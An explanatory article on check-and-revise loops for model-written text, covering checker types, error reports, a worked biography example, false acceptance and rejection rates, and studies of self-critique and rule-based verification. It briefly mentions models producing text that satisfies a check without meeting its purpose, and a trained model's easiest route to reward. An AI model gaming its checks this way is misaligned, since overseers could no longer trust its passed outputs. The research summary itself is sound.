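# Check-and-revise loops for text written by language models

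## How a check-and-revise loop works

A check-and-revise loop is a procedure for producing text that meets stated requirements. A language model writes a draft, a checker tests it, and the model revises the draft or writes a new one until a draft passes or the budget runs out. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the preceding text, and writes by picking one piece after another. Its developers fit those probabilities to a very large body of existing text and then train the model further to follow instructions. The model can then turn a request into a fluent page, but nothing in this process guarantees the right length or the right dates.

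### The parts

The writer is a language model with a task, and the checker is whatever accepts or rejects its draft. The checker may be rule-based, a program that applies stated rules and always gives the same verdict on the same draft, or a model judge, a language model asked for a verdict. In self-critique, the writing model judges its own draft without outside evidence. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) built an early and much-copied version in *SELF-REFINE*. It uses a single model with separate prompts for writing a draft, commenting on it and rewriting it using the comments, for at most four rounds.

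The error report is the feedback the writer receives on a failed draft. It can be a bare "fail" or a list of every violation. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used very detailed reports in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. For a length rule, their checker reports the current word count, the target, how many words to add or delete, and any missing required phrase. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) checked model-written explanations of credit-card recommendations against the output of the program that had chosen the cards. The repair prompt repeats the original prompt and adds up to ten error lines, such as "citedEntity not allowed: amex-gold", and an instruction to produce a corrected version.

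Put together, the loop looks like this, with T as the number of revisions allowed:

```
draft = write(task)
for round = 0 to T:
    passed, report = check(task, draft)
    if passed: return draft, "passed"
    if round < T:
        draft = revise(task, draft, report)
return draft, "budget spent"
```

The check runs one more time than the revision, so that the last revision is also checked. Jiang and colleagues set T at 8 and define a pass by the product J = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ, where each c is 1 if the draft meets that rule and 0 otherwise. J is 1 only when a single draft meets every rule, so a revision that fixes one rule but breaks another still fails.

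Designers most easily neglect the stopping rule, and they differ on the last line of the pseudocode. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, wants every loop to end in a named state (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, exhausted) and never to count an exhausted budget as success. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), a system that writes literature surveys, is more lenient. A rule-based checker gives each paragraph up to six attempts, then a model reviews the whole subsection for up to three rounds. If the subsection still hasn't passed, the system keeps the latest complete version. Both choices can be sensible, but a reader of the finished survey cannot tell which subsections passed.

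### A worked example

Take a biography of at most 120 words. Its subject, Edda Korvin, is invented, and the writer receives only this table:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Edda Korvin, limnologist (a scientist who studies lakes) |
| Birth and death | Velm, 1911; Velm, 1979 |
| Degree | Chemistry, University of Velm, 1934 |
| Fieldwork | Oxygen in Lake Sarn, measured by night, 1938 to 1946 |
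| Finding | On still summer nights the oxygen near the lake bed falls almost to zero |
| Book | *The Breathing Lake*, 1947 |
| Letter, 1949 | "Measure at night, or you will only ever know half the lake." |
| Town | The tannery on Lake Sarn closed in 1952 |
| Post | Professor, University of Velm, 1955 to 1976 |

A rule-based checker applies four rules:

1. The text has at most 120 words.
2. Every year in the text occurs in the table.
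3. Every quotation occurs in the table, character for character.
4. The text contains none of the banned words "groundbreaking", "legacy" and "testament".

The first draft:

> Edda Korvin was a limnologist, a scientist who studies lakes. She was born in Velm in 1911 and took a degree in chemistry at the university there in 1934. From 1938 to 1946 she measured the oxygen in Lake Sarn at night and found that on still summer nights it falls almost to zero near the lake bed. She published the results in a book, *The Breathing Lake*, in 1948. In a letter of 1949 she wrote, "Measure at night, or you will know only half the lake." Her findings led the town to close its lakeside tannery in 1952. She was professor at Velm from 1955 to 1976 and died there in 1979.

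The error report:

```
FAIL (4 violations)
Length: 123 words, limit 120. Remove at least 3.
Year not in table: 1948.
Quotation not in table: "Measure at night, or you will know only half the lake."
Banned word: groundbreaking.
```

The second draft:

Edda Korvin was a limnologist, a scientist who studies lakes. She was born in Velm in 1911 and took a degree in chemistry at the university there in 1934. From 1938 to 1946 she measured the oxygen in Lake Sarn at night, and found that on still summer nights it falls almost to zero near the lake bed. She published the results in *The Breathing Lake* in 1947. In a 1949 letter she wrote, "Measure at night, or you will only ever know half the lake." Her findings led the town to close its lakeside tannery in 1952. She was professor at Velm from 1955 to 1976 and died there in 1979.

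This draft has 114 words and no violations, so it passes. The previous draft was too long, so the revision cut the remark about sleeping colleagues. The table didn't support that remark, but no rule had flagged it.

The sentence about the tannery passed both rounds unchanged. Suppose the tannery actually closed because its owner went bankrupt. The table lists a book in 1947 and a closure in 1952 but doesn't connect them, so the writer supplied the connection. The sentence breaks no rule, because the year is right and it contains no quotation or banned word. Pagnoni and colleagues, whose typology of errors in summaries appears in the survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), call a wrong connection between statements a discourse link error. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, lists six ways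 a model's reply can fail. It describes the last, "plausible but wrong", as a class that nobody can detect from the reply alone. Detecting such an error takes a source to compare with, a second reader or a person.

A better rule can shrink that class somewhat. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026) describe a detector they wrote to find prognostic wording (claims about how patients will fare later) in the conclusions of studies that examined each person only once. It flagged a model-written manuscript about obesity and diabetes, which then went back for rewording. A similar rule for biographies could flag "led" and "because" wherever the table has no entry for a cause. That rule would catch the tannery sentence but miss "Her book appeared in 1947, and in 1952 the town closed its tannery", which would leave many readers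 with the same false belief.

### Form, record and judgment

The word limit and the banned words are checks of form, for which the program needs only the draft. The rules on years and quotations are checks against a record, because the program has to compare the draft with the table. Whether Korvin's findings closed the tannery and whether the biography is worth reading are judgments of truth or quality. Nam and colleagues make about the same division in practice. A program can settle anything that requires only a lookup or a sum, and they leave questions of interpretation, such as whether a conclusion goes further than the study allows, to a human or a separate model.

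A check against a record provides only a limited guarantee. The rule on years tests only whether a year occurs somewhere in the table, so "Born in Velm in 1934" would pass. If the table itself had the wrong year for the book, the loop would force that error into every draft. Gupta describes a "verified" label as applying only to the fields that the checker inspects, not to the prose around them.

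The kind of question is also separate from the kind of checker. A model can do the comparing with the record, as in *RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing long documents from private sources. One model splits each section into single factual claims, the system retrieves passages for each claim, and a second model labels the claim supported, unsupported or contradicted. The section passes if at least 80 percent of its claims have support. Otherwise the failed claims go back for revision together with new evidence, for up to three rounds. Such a checker might well notice that nothing in the table supports the link between the findings and the tannery. But the biography makes about ten claims, and one failure leaves it at roughly 90 percent, so it would pass anyway. (Macedo ranks checkers on a ladder from deterministic tests down to human approval, a scheme that belongs with the case for fixed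 rules.)

### Right and wrong verdicts

A check has four possible outcomes:

| | The checker passes it | The checker fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Good draft | Right acceptance | Wrong rejection |
| Bad draft | Wrong acceptance | Right rejection |

The false acceptance rate, f = P(pass | bad), is the share of bad drafts that the checker passes. The false rejection rate, g = P(fail | good), is the share of good drafts that it fails.

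The check was right to reject the first Korvin draft and wrong to accept the second. It would wrongly reject a version of the second draft that put the quotation first, ended it with a comma, and continued "she wrote in a letter of 1949". Any editor would allow the comma, but the letter has a full stop there, so a character-for-character comparison would fail. Gupta found both kinds of error in practice by having three people compare 25 claims with the evidence, without showing them the checker's verdicts. The checker had rejected four claims that all three people accepted, mainly because it treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. It had also passed one claim that all three rejected. The prose in that claim mentioned "general purchases", which was not on the list of permitted names, but the model had left blank the fields that the checker reads.

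Both rates depend on what counts as good. The checker was right to accept the second draft if a good biography only has to obey the four rules, but wrong if a good biography has to be true. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of checkers used in training, make the same point about mathematics, where accepting a right answer reached by faulty steps is a mistake only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning. They also cite measurements showing that both rates can differ widely between checkers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had an f of zero and a g of 10.4 percent, while a language model had an f of 33.6 percent and a g of 16.2 percent.

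The meaning of "false positive" varies between papers. Gupta and Joshi use it for a wrong acceptance, whereas Nam and colleagues use it for a wrong rejection (a false alarm).

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats f as a property of the individual draft, so the same checker can have a different f for each of a writer's mistakes. In the biography, the four rules always catch the year 1948 and never catch the tannery sentence, so an average over the two would be wrong for both. The share of bad texts among those that pass is a different quantity from f, since it also depends on how many drafts were bad to begin with.

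### Revising or redrawing, delivering or training

The pseudocode revises the failed draft. Replacing `revise(task, draft, report)` with `write(task)` makes the loop resample instead, which means it discards the failed draft and writes a new one without referring to it. Resampling needs some randomness in the writer. Handschuh and colleagues point out that at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next piece of text, the same request produces the same reply. A reviser working from a list of violations tends to keep what the list does not mention, which is how the tannery sentence survived. A new draft might have left the tannery out, or might have introduced a new mistake. A revision can also make a draft worse as well as better, and how often each happens matters most for deciding when to stop.

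Failed drafts may be worth keeping. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) found that text from a failed attempt at a problem can improve a later answer, and that excerpts from the end of the attempt help more than excerpts of similar length from the beginning. The experiments do not show whether this works better than starting afresh.

The loop's handling of failures also depends on what the text is for. A loop that delivers text to a reader must return something, even if only part of the draft or a notice of failure. Gupta's system shows the user the claims that passed and silently drops the rest. A loop that makes training data can discard failures. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes one that allows five rounds for each reference answer, needs 2.3 on average, and discards whatever never passes. The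 AllSpark Team (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, generated questions that a model should be able to answer only with a given document at hand, and 32.5 percent of the samples failed the check. The pipeline combined revising and resampling by writing a new question for each failed sample with the reason for the rejection in the prompt. It discarded the sample if it failed again. Text that is wrongly accepted misleads the reader when it is delivered, and becomes an example for the next model to imitate when it is used for training.

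### Four views and what divides them

People who build these loops disagree about which part deserves the effort, and their positions come down to four:

- A capable model can find and mend the faults in its own draft if the prompt asks for specific comments, so the loop needs no outside checker.
- A program should settle everything that counting or lookup can settle, because its verdicts are repeatable and open to inspection.
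- Most of what matters in a text takes reading to assess, so a language model should do the judging, preferably one that did not write the draft.
- A failed draft is better discarded than repaired, and the budget should go on new drafts and on choosing well among them.

Which of these is right depends on measurable facts about models and checkers, such as whether a model can act on a complete and correct error report, whether revision produces text that satisfies the check but misses its purpose, and when another round does more harm than good. It also depends on whether checked revision makes text more accurate or only more compliant, whether texts that go through the same loop grow more alike, and how training on the text that passed affects a model.

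## The case for letting a model criticize its own draft

Self-critique uses the fewest resources of these loops because it has no separate checker. The best argument for it is that noticing a flaw is often easier than avoiding it. A language model writes a text piece by piece and cannot take any piece back, but when it rereads, it has the whole text available. Boolean satisfiability puzzles show the difference most clearly. The solver must make each variable true or false so that every condition in a long list holds. Finding a solution can take a very long search, while checking a proposed one takes a single pass down the list. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models 234 of these puzzles and then had each model recheck its own answers. Rechecking raised the share solved by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, from 75.6 percent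 to 93.6 percent without making any right answer wrong.

Self-critique also needs only a prompt, and it can check for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a rule, such as whether a reply is condescending or an opening paragraph is dull. In the Korvin biography, a prompt like "list every statement that the table does not support" might well catch the claim about the tannery, which passed all four rules. But the model may rate the claim as plausible when it checks the draft, just as it did when writing it.

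### Self-Refine and Constitutional AI

In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues put most of the work into the comments. The prompt for them contains worked examples and asks for feedback that is specific (it names the phrase at fault) and actionable (it names a change). The rewriting prompt then includes every earlier draft with its comments, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. They tried this on seven tasks with three OpenAI models of the time. Each cell gives the score of the first draft and the score after self-critique:

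| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a passage with the opposite sentiment | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Inventing an acronym | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Writing with 20 to 30 given concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
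| Making code more readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The first four rows concern language tasks, though the texts are short. The scores in the first three measure which version a judge preferred in a side-by-side comparison. People did some of the judging and GPT-4 did some, and using the same model to write and judge can inflate the score. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges in 68 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the task.

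Specific comments helped. When ChatGPT rewrote a passage to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and zero with none. Human judges also preferred the refined text to each of four fresh drafts from the same model. That comparison gives refinement some advantage, because four rounds of commenting and rewriting can take nine calls to the model, while the four fresh drafts take only four.

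Mathematics scores barely improved because ChatGPT said everything looked good in 94 percent of its comments on its own solutions. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 points. Madaan and colleagues, whose paper made the method popular, also read through 35 failures in mathematics and code. The criticism was usually at fault. It had proposed a bad fix in 61 percent of these cases and put the error in the wrong place in 33 percent, while the model had botched the rewriting in only 6 percent.

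Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had used a similar step a few months earlier at Anthropic to make training data for a less harmful assistant. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. They then used one prewritten instruction to have the model identify what was harmful or illegal in its reply, and another to have it rewrite the reply without that content. In its revision, the model advises against the break-in and mentions the legal risk. They repeated this process four times for each prompt, each time with an instruction drawn at random from 16 written principles.

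Bai and colleagues scored the results with a separate model fitted to human preferences. Harmlessness rose with every revision, and they judged that the first revision removed most of the harm. Helpfulness, however, fell. This is probably the best early result for this view because it concerns prose and a quality that would be very hard to write as a rule.

The evidence that critique itself helps is weaker. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet revision still improved the responses. Skipping the critique and asking directly for a harmless rewrite gave worse results with small models but made no noticeable difference with large ones (up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts). The instruction already named the kind of fault to remove, so a large model could apply it without first diagnosing the draft.

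### With and without the right answer

The main objection came from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They noticed that some of the most impressive gains in earlier work came from loops in which the experimenters compared the model's answer with the correct one after each round and stopped if the two matched.

This inflates the result because the loop revises only wrong answers. The damage rate is therefore zero by construction, and any change that happens to produce the right answer counts as a gain. Blind guessing would also improve on a multiple-choice test, since the loop would keep allowing guesses until one was right. The setup also requires an answer key, and anyone who has one doesn't need the model's answer.

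Huang and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of loop both ways, for at most two rounds. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
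| GPT-3.5, multi-step factual questions | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, multi-step factual questions | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain turns into a loss. Accuracy on common-sense questions probably collapses because the wrong options tend to look relevant, so an instruction to find problems pushes the model toward another option. Huang and colleagues also tried other wordings of the feedback prompt on two more models. Some did less damage and some did more, but none produced a gain. Some of the losses are small enough to be noise, since GPT-4 answered only 200 questions on each of the first two tests and 100 on the third. But GPT-3.5's 34-point drop on 1,221 questions is too large to be noise, and so is the drop in mathematics from 62.0 to 36.5 percent for Llama-2, an open model from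 Meta.

A second comparison, between multi-agent debate and majority voting, gave each method nine responses per question. In debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise. Debate scored 83.0 percent on the school mathematics test, while a majority vote over independent answers scored 88.2 percent. The apparent benefit of criticism came from having several answers, and voting used them better. This result does not carry over directly to prose, because there is no way to take a majority vote over essays.

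The third finding concerns prose. In Self-Refine's task of writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts, the first prompt did not clearly require the text to include all of them, but the feedback prompt did. With those prompts, self-critique raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0 to 61.1 percent in the version of GPT-3.5 that Huang and colleagues tested. They then added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts. Coverage reached 81.8 percent in a single call, and applying self-critique to that draft lowered it to 75.1 percent. Much of the reported gain had come from the clearer instruction in the feedback prompt.

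Huang and colleagues did not rerun the other language tasks in Self-Refine. They expect self-critique to work better for style and safety, because a model can judge whether a reply is inappropriate more reliably than whether its own reasoning is sound.

### Training the model to correct itself

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) accept that prompting alone fails and treat the failure as a gap in training. Before they trained it to self-correct, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems on its first attempt and 41.4 percent on its second. On the second attempt, it corrected wrong answers to 4.6 percent of all problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8 percent. The instruction between attempts suggested that there might be an error, which may explain some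 of the newly wrong answers.

The researchers trained the model to reproduce its own successful revisions, but this did not fix the problem, and the second attempt still fell to 41.2 percent. Training on wrong solutions paired with right ones worked slightly better, with a gain of 1.8 points on the second attempt. That gain disappeared when they added examples in which a right answer stays unchanged. The researchers identify two causes. First, a model trained on a fixed collection of mistakes gets better at correcting those mistakes, but its own mistakes change as it trains. Second, the easiest way for the model to score well is to give the best first answer it can and then leave it alone.

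SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries, receives a reward and adjusts. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the model would have written before this training, so that the model cannot simply improve its first attempt instead. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. After this training, the second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than the first, whereas before it had scored 11.2 points lower.

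This shows that the weakness is not permanent. But training required an answer key for every problem, though the finished model doesn't need one, and the tests covered only mathematics and code. A biography has no answer key, so training a model to revise biographies would require a judge instead.

### Many unreliable rounds

Another reply is that the loop can help even though each round is unreliable. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats each round of checking and rewriting as a random step between right and wrong answers. If a round is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, then after enough rounds more than half of the parallel runs will hold a right answer, and a majority vote will find it. No single verdict has to be correct, because no verdict ends the loop.

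One test of this used a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters and 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model had failed nine of the problems even by majority vote over 128 attempts. With 64 parallel runs of up to 80 rounds each, the majority vote was correct on five of the nine. On one problem about a hexagon, the share of correct answers rose from 18 to 80 percent. On another, about a pentagon, none of the 128 single attempts had succeeded, but a quarter of the answers were correct after the loop. That was enough to win the vote because the wrong answers were scattered across different values. Across all 60 problems, average accuracy rose from 82.8 to 89.3 percent on the 2024 competition and from 74.4 to 83.4 percent on the 2025 one.

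Liu and colleagues also ran a loop that relied on the model's own verdicts. It accepted a solution after five consecutive passes and stopped after ten consecutive failures. It solved only two of the nine problems. It missed some of the others because it stopped too early, and one because it accepted a wrong solution.

The method makes more than 10,000 calls for one problem (64 runs of 80 rounds, with two calls per round), compared with 128 for the plain vote. More plain voting might not have helped, since a larger sample only identifies the most common answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is right. Still, this is not the equal-compute comparison that Huang and colleagues asked for. The final vote also needs answers that either match or don't, so it has no obvious counterpart for prose.

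The argument also assumes that the two rates stay the same from round to round. A finding in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, February 2026) casts doubt on this, at least for loops that act on their own verdicts. The study tested eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. In its loop, the model writes a solution in separate steps. If the model judges the result wrong, it looks for the first faulty step, goes back to the point before that step and continues from there.

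In later rounds the models flagged more of the wrong answers but also rejected more and more of the right ones. This may be partly a selection effect, since the problems that last several rounds are the ones a model finds hard to judge. Whatever the cause, with one verdict per round the loop spoiled 10.9 percent of the answers that were right at first and corrected 6.2 percent of those that were wrong. Taking nine verdicts and revising only if all nine were "wrong" lowered these rates to 6.0 percent and 3.5 percent.

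Samanta and colleagues return to the first draft whenever the loop ends without the model approving its own answer, because loops that ended this way had spoiled 77.4 percent of the right answers. Loops that ended with approval had spoiled only 2.5 percent of the right answers and repaired 6.4 percent of the wrong ones. With this safeguard, the loop repairs more answers than it spoils. When the answer key supplied the verdicts, the same models improved by 20 to 40 percent. They could often find and fix an error once they knew there was one, but they could not reliably tell whether an answer was wrong.

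### Newer models and longer texts

Most of the models above are old or small. In tests in June 2026, Stav and colleagues got better results from self-critique. With results pooled over five models, it improved scores on every benchmark, including hard reasoning problems and word games. The strongest model gained least. On one set of reasoning problems with open answers, Gemini 3 Pro went from 80.9 to 82.3 percent, while DeepSeek V3.1 went from 35.3 to 47.0. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while reasoning, leaving less for a second pass to fix. They compared self-critique only with a single answer, so their results do not show that it beats using the same number of calls to generate new answers.

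Their breakdown by task fits poorly with the claim that self-critique helps where rules cannot. Two model judges rated how easy it is to verify an answer in each of 23 kinds of problem, and self-critique tended to help more where verification was easier. Scores rose 12.7 points on time arithmetic and 0.3 on judging cartoon captions, but fell 3.4 on spotting sarcasm and 4.3 on recommending films. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7 percent of turns, which lowered its score. The largest and most consistent gains came from the satisfiability puzzles, where a few lines of code could check every answer without error.

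Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Revision is riskier when more of the first answers are right. If a is the share of first answers that are right, one round changes accuracy by (1 − a)α − aβ, where α is the share of wrong answers it repairs and β is the share of right answers it damages. On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35 percent of its wrong answers and damaged only 5.4 percent of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones.

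All of these 2026 tests use puzzles, games or short answers. The main evidence for longer prose is *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. About a third of the problems are mathematics, and the rest include essay questions from Korean universities and the California bar examination. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against that problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. The models had up to five turns and could choose to stop earlier.

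The models barely improved when they revised their answers without feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and ended at 31.3 percent, GPT-5 reached 29.1 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. When the prompt listed the items an answer had missed, most of the large models passed 90 percent by the fifth turn, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 percent. Here too, the models could fix the faults they were told about but mostly failed to find them on their own.

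The test is hard for self-critique because the models never see the checklist and partly have to guess what an examiner wanted. Law was a partial exception, as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved noticeably there without help, perhaps because bar exam answers follow conventions that a model can recall and check its draft against. A model with a clear brief might do better. None of these studies covers the stronger models released since.

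## The case for checking by fixed rules

If models can fix faults that someone points out but often fail to find them, something else should find them. People who favor fixed rules conclude that the check outside the writing model limits how well a loop can work, and that a program should decide every question it can.

The case for fixed rules is mostly practical. Because the verdicts are repeatable, a designer can test the checker once and rely on the result. A confident tone or a request for approval in the draft doesn't change how a rule counts words. Counting words also takes very little computation, whereas a model judge needs another model call in every round. Each rejection comes from a particular line of code, which anyone can read and correct. These advantages don't make a rule a good one, though, and a checker with a mistake in it repeats the mistake on every draft.

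### How the checkers work

The simplest rules count things or match patterns. To check the word limit on the Korvin biography, a program splits the text at the spaces and counts the pieces. For the rule on years, it looks for four digits in a row and searches the table for them. The designer still has to decide whether "night-time" counts as one word or two, and what to do about phrases like "the late thirties", which a search for four digits misses.

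Schema validation works on text in labeled fields. The model fills in a record with entries such as `born: 1911` and `degree: 1934`, and a schema lists the required fields, the type of each and sometimes the permitted values. A program compares the record with the schema and reports where each mismatch occurs, for example "born: expected a number, found 'unknown'". This still checks only form, so a wrong year would pass.

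A database lookup can catch a wrong value. Once the value has a label, the program can compare it with the matching entry. The hard part is usually deciding whether two entries match, since "Velm University" and "University of Velm" are different strings.

Quotation matching searches the source for the quoted words as one unbroken string. A practical version first standardizes quotation marks and spacing and ignores punctuation at the end of the quotation, which would prevent the wrong rejection over a comma described earlier. Every such allowance also lets some misquotations pass. For example, a program that ignored all punctuation would accept a quotation even if a missing comma changed its meaning.

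Some requirements concern how the parts of an answer fit together. In graph coloring, the task is to color the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. The whole checker fits in a few lines:

```
for a, b in edges:
    if color[a] == color[b]:
        report(a, b, "connected but the same color")
```

Plan checkers go through the proposed actions in order and test whether each is possible at that point and whether the last one reaches the goal. Solvers search for an answer that meets all the stated conditions, or show that none exists. Proof checkers, the strictest of the three, take an argument written in a formal language and accept a step only if it follows from earlier steps by a permitted rule. Passing the check shows that the theorem follows from its assumptions as written, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

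### Blocking errors as the model writes

All of these programs wait for a finished draft. Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is choosing each token (a word or piece of a word). A program works out which tokens the rules allow next, sets the probability of the others to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) m(t) / Σ p(u) m(u)

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, m(t) is 1 if the rules allow that token and 0 if they do not, and the sum runs over all tokens u. This is very effective for a schema, since the model cannot produce a malformed record unless it runs out of space before finishing. It could also have prevented the misquotation in the first Korvin draft. After an opening quotation mark, the program would have allowed only words that continue a passage in the letter.

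Blocking a token during writing produces different texts from discarding bad drafts, though. Suppose a model begins a sentence with "Her" 90 percent of the time and "The" 10 percent. After "Her" it writes "legacy" 90 percent of the time and "book" 10 percent, and after "The" it always writes "lake". If the loop discards every draft with the banned word "legacy", 47 percent of the remaining drafts begin "Her book" and 53 percent "The lake". If the program blocks "legacy" during writing, 90 percent of drafts begin "Her book", because the model has already written "Her" when the ban takes effect. A ban can therefore push a model into continuations it had given a low probability, and these may read badly.

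Constrained decoding also needs rules that a program can apply to an unfinished text. It could stop the biography at exactly 120 words, but that might be in the middle of a sentence. And it needs access to the model's probabilities, so people who use a model through an online service can usually apply only the constraints that the service offers. A sensible design might use constrained decoding for the format and check the content afterward.

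### Loops with and without an outside check

Early evidence for outside checks came from Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*. They gave models a tool for each kind of task and then ran the same loop without it. For factual questions, the tool was a Google search that returned up to 400 characters from the top page. For mathematics, it ran the Python program that the model had written. For offensive language, it was Perspective API, a service that scores text for insults, profanity and similar faults. These are the results for ChatGPT:

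| Task | First answer | Revised without tool | Revised with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| Trivia | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| Multi-step factual questions | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| School mathematics | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Simple word problems | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics with tables | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 19.2 | 22.3 | 4.0 |

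The first three rows measure word overlap with a reference answer, and the next three give the percentage of right answers. The last row gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was probably toxic.

The tools helped most where they supplied something the model lacked, such as a fact from the web. Running the code increased ChatGPT's gain by only one or two points. The large drop in toxicity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same service guided the revisions and scored the results. The question-answering loop relied only partly on fixed rules, since ChatGPT still had to read the search results and decide whether its answer was wrong.

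Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran a cleaner comparison. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24. The others were graph coloring, block-stacking plans (Blocksworld) and the same sort of plans with disguised names for the actions (Mystery Blocksworld). Either GPT-4 or a program checked the answers, for up to 15 rounds. The program was sound, meaning that it never passed a wrong answer. It also accepted every right one, so f and g were both zero. The table gives the percentage solved:

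| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 checks | Program replies "wrong" | Program names first error | 15 fresh answers, program picks | 15 fresh answers, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Checking its own answers made GPT-4's results worse on three of the four tasks, mainly because it rejected good answers and then replaced them. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 valid colorings and 100 of 103 valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld. It rejected only 24 of 155 valid plans in ordinary Blocksworld, the one task where self-checking helped. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equaled 24 and still marked it wrong.

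The last two columns are probably the best evidence for this view. Both methods use 15 fresh answers, but a majority vote does little better than a single answer, while a program that can check whether an answer is right finds many more right answers. The objection to loops that consult an answer key does not apply here, because the coloring program needs only the network and would work just as well for someone who does not know a solution.

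Stechly and colleagues conclude that the detail in the error report matters little. That fits three of the four problems, but in Blocksworld naming the first error raised the result from 60 to 87 percent. Listing every error did slightly worse than naming the first one wherever they tried both. Fresh answers did about as well as revisions on most problems, so the experiment supports using a sound checker much more clearly than it supports revision. Revision may have more of an advantage with a search engine, which adds facts. In CRITIC, revising with search results beat choosing the best of several new answers by 3.3 to 4.5 points, though both methods used the answer key.

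### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, turned these findings into a general design. A language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics tests it. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible or a travel plan stays within budget. Soft critics check style and preferences, and may be language models. A controller combines their feedback into the next prompt, and the loop returns a plan only when every hard critic has passed it. People help build the critics and clarify the problem, but do not take part in each round.

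The guarantee covers the plans that the loop produces, not how often it produces one. With a plan validator as the critic, success reached 82 percent in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70 percent on logistics problems, but only about 10 percent in Mystery Blocksworld. On a travel-planning test where GPT-3.5 Turbo had managed 0.7 percent, Kambhampati and colleagues report roughly a sixfold improvement, which would still leave most trips unplanned. Encouragingly, models could write many of the critics themselves. A person can inspect such a program once, while a model judge's verdicts would need checking on every draft.

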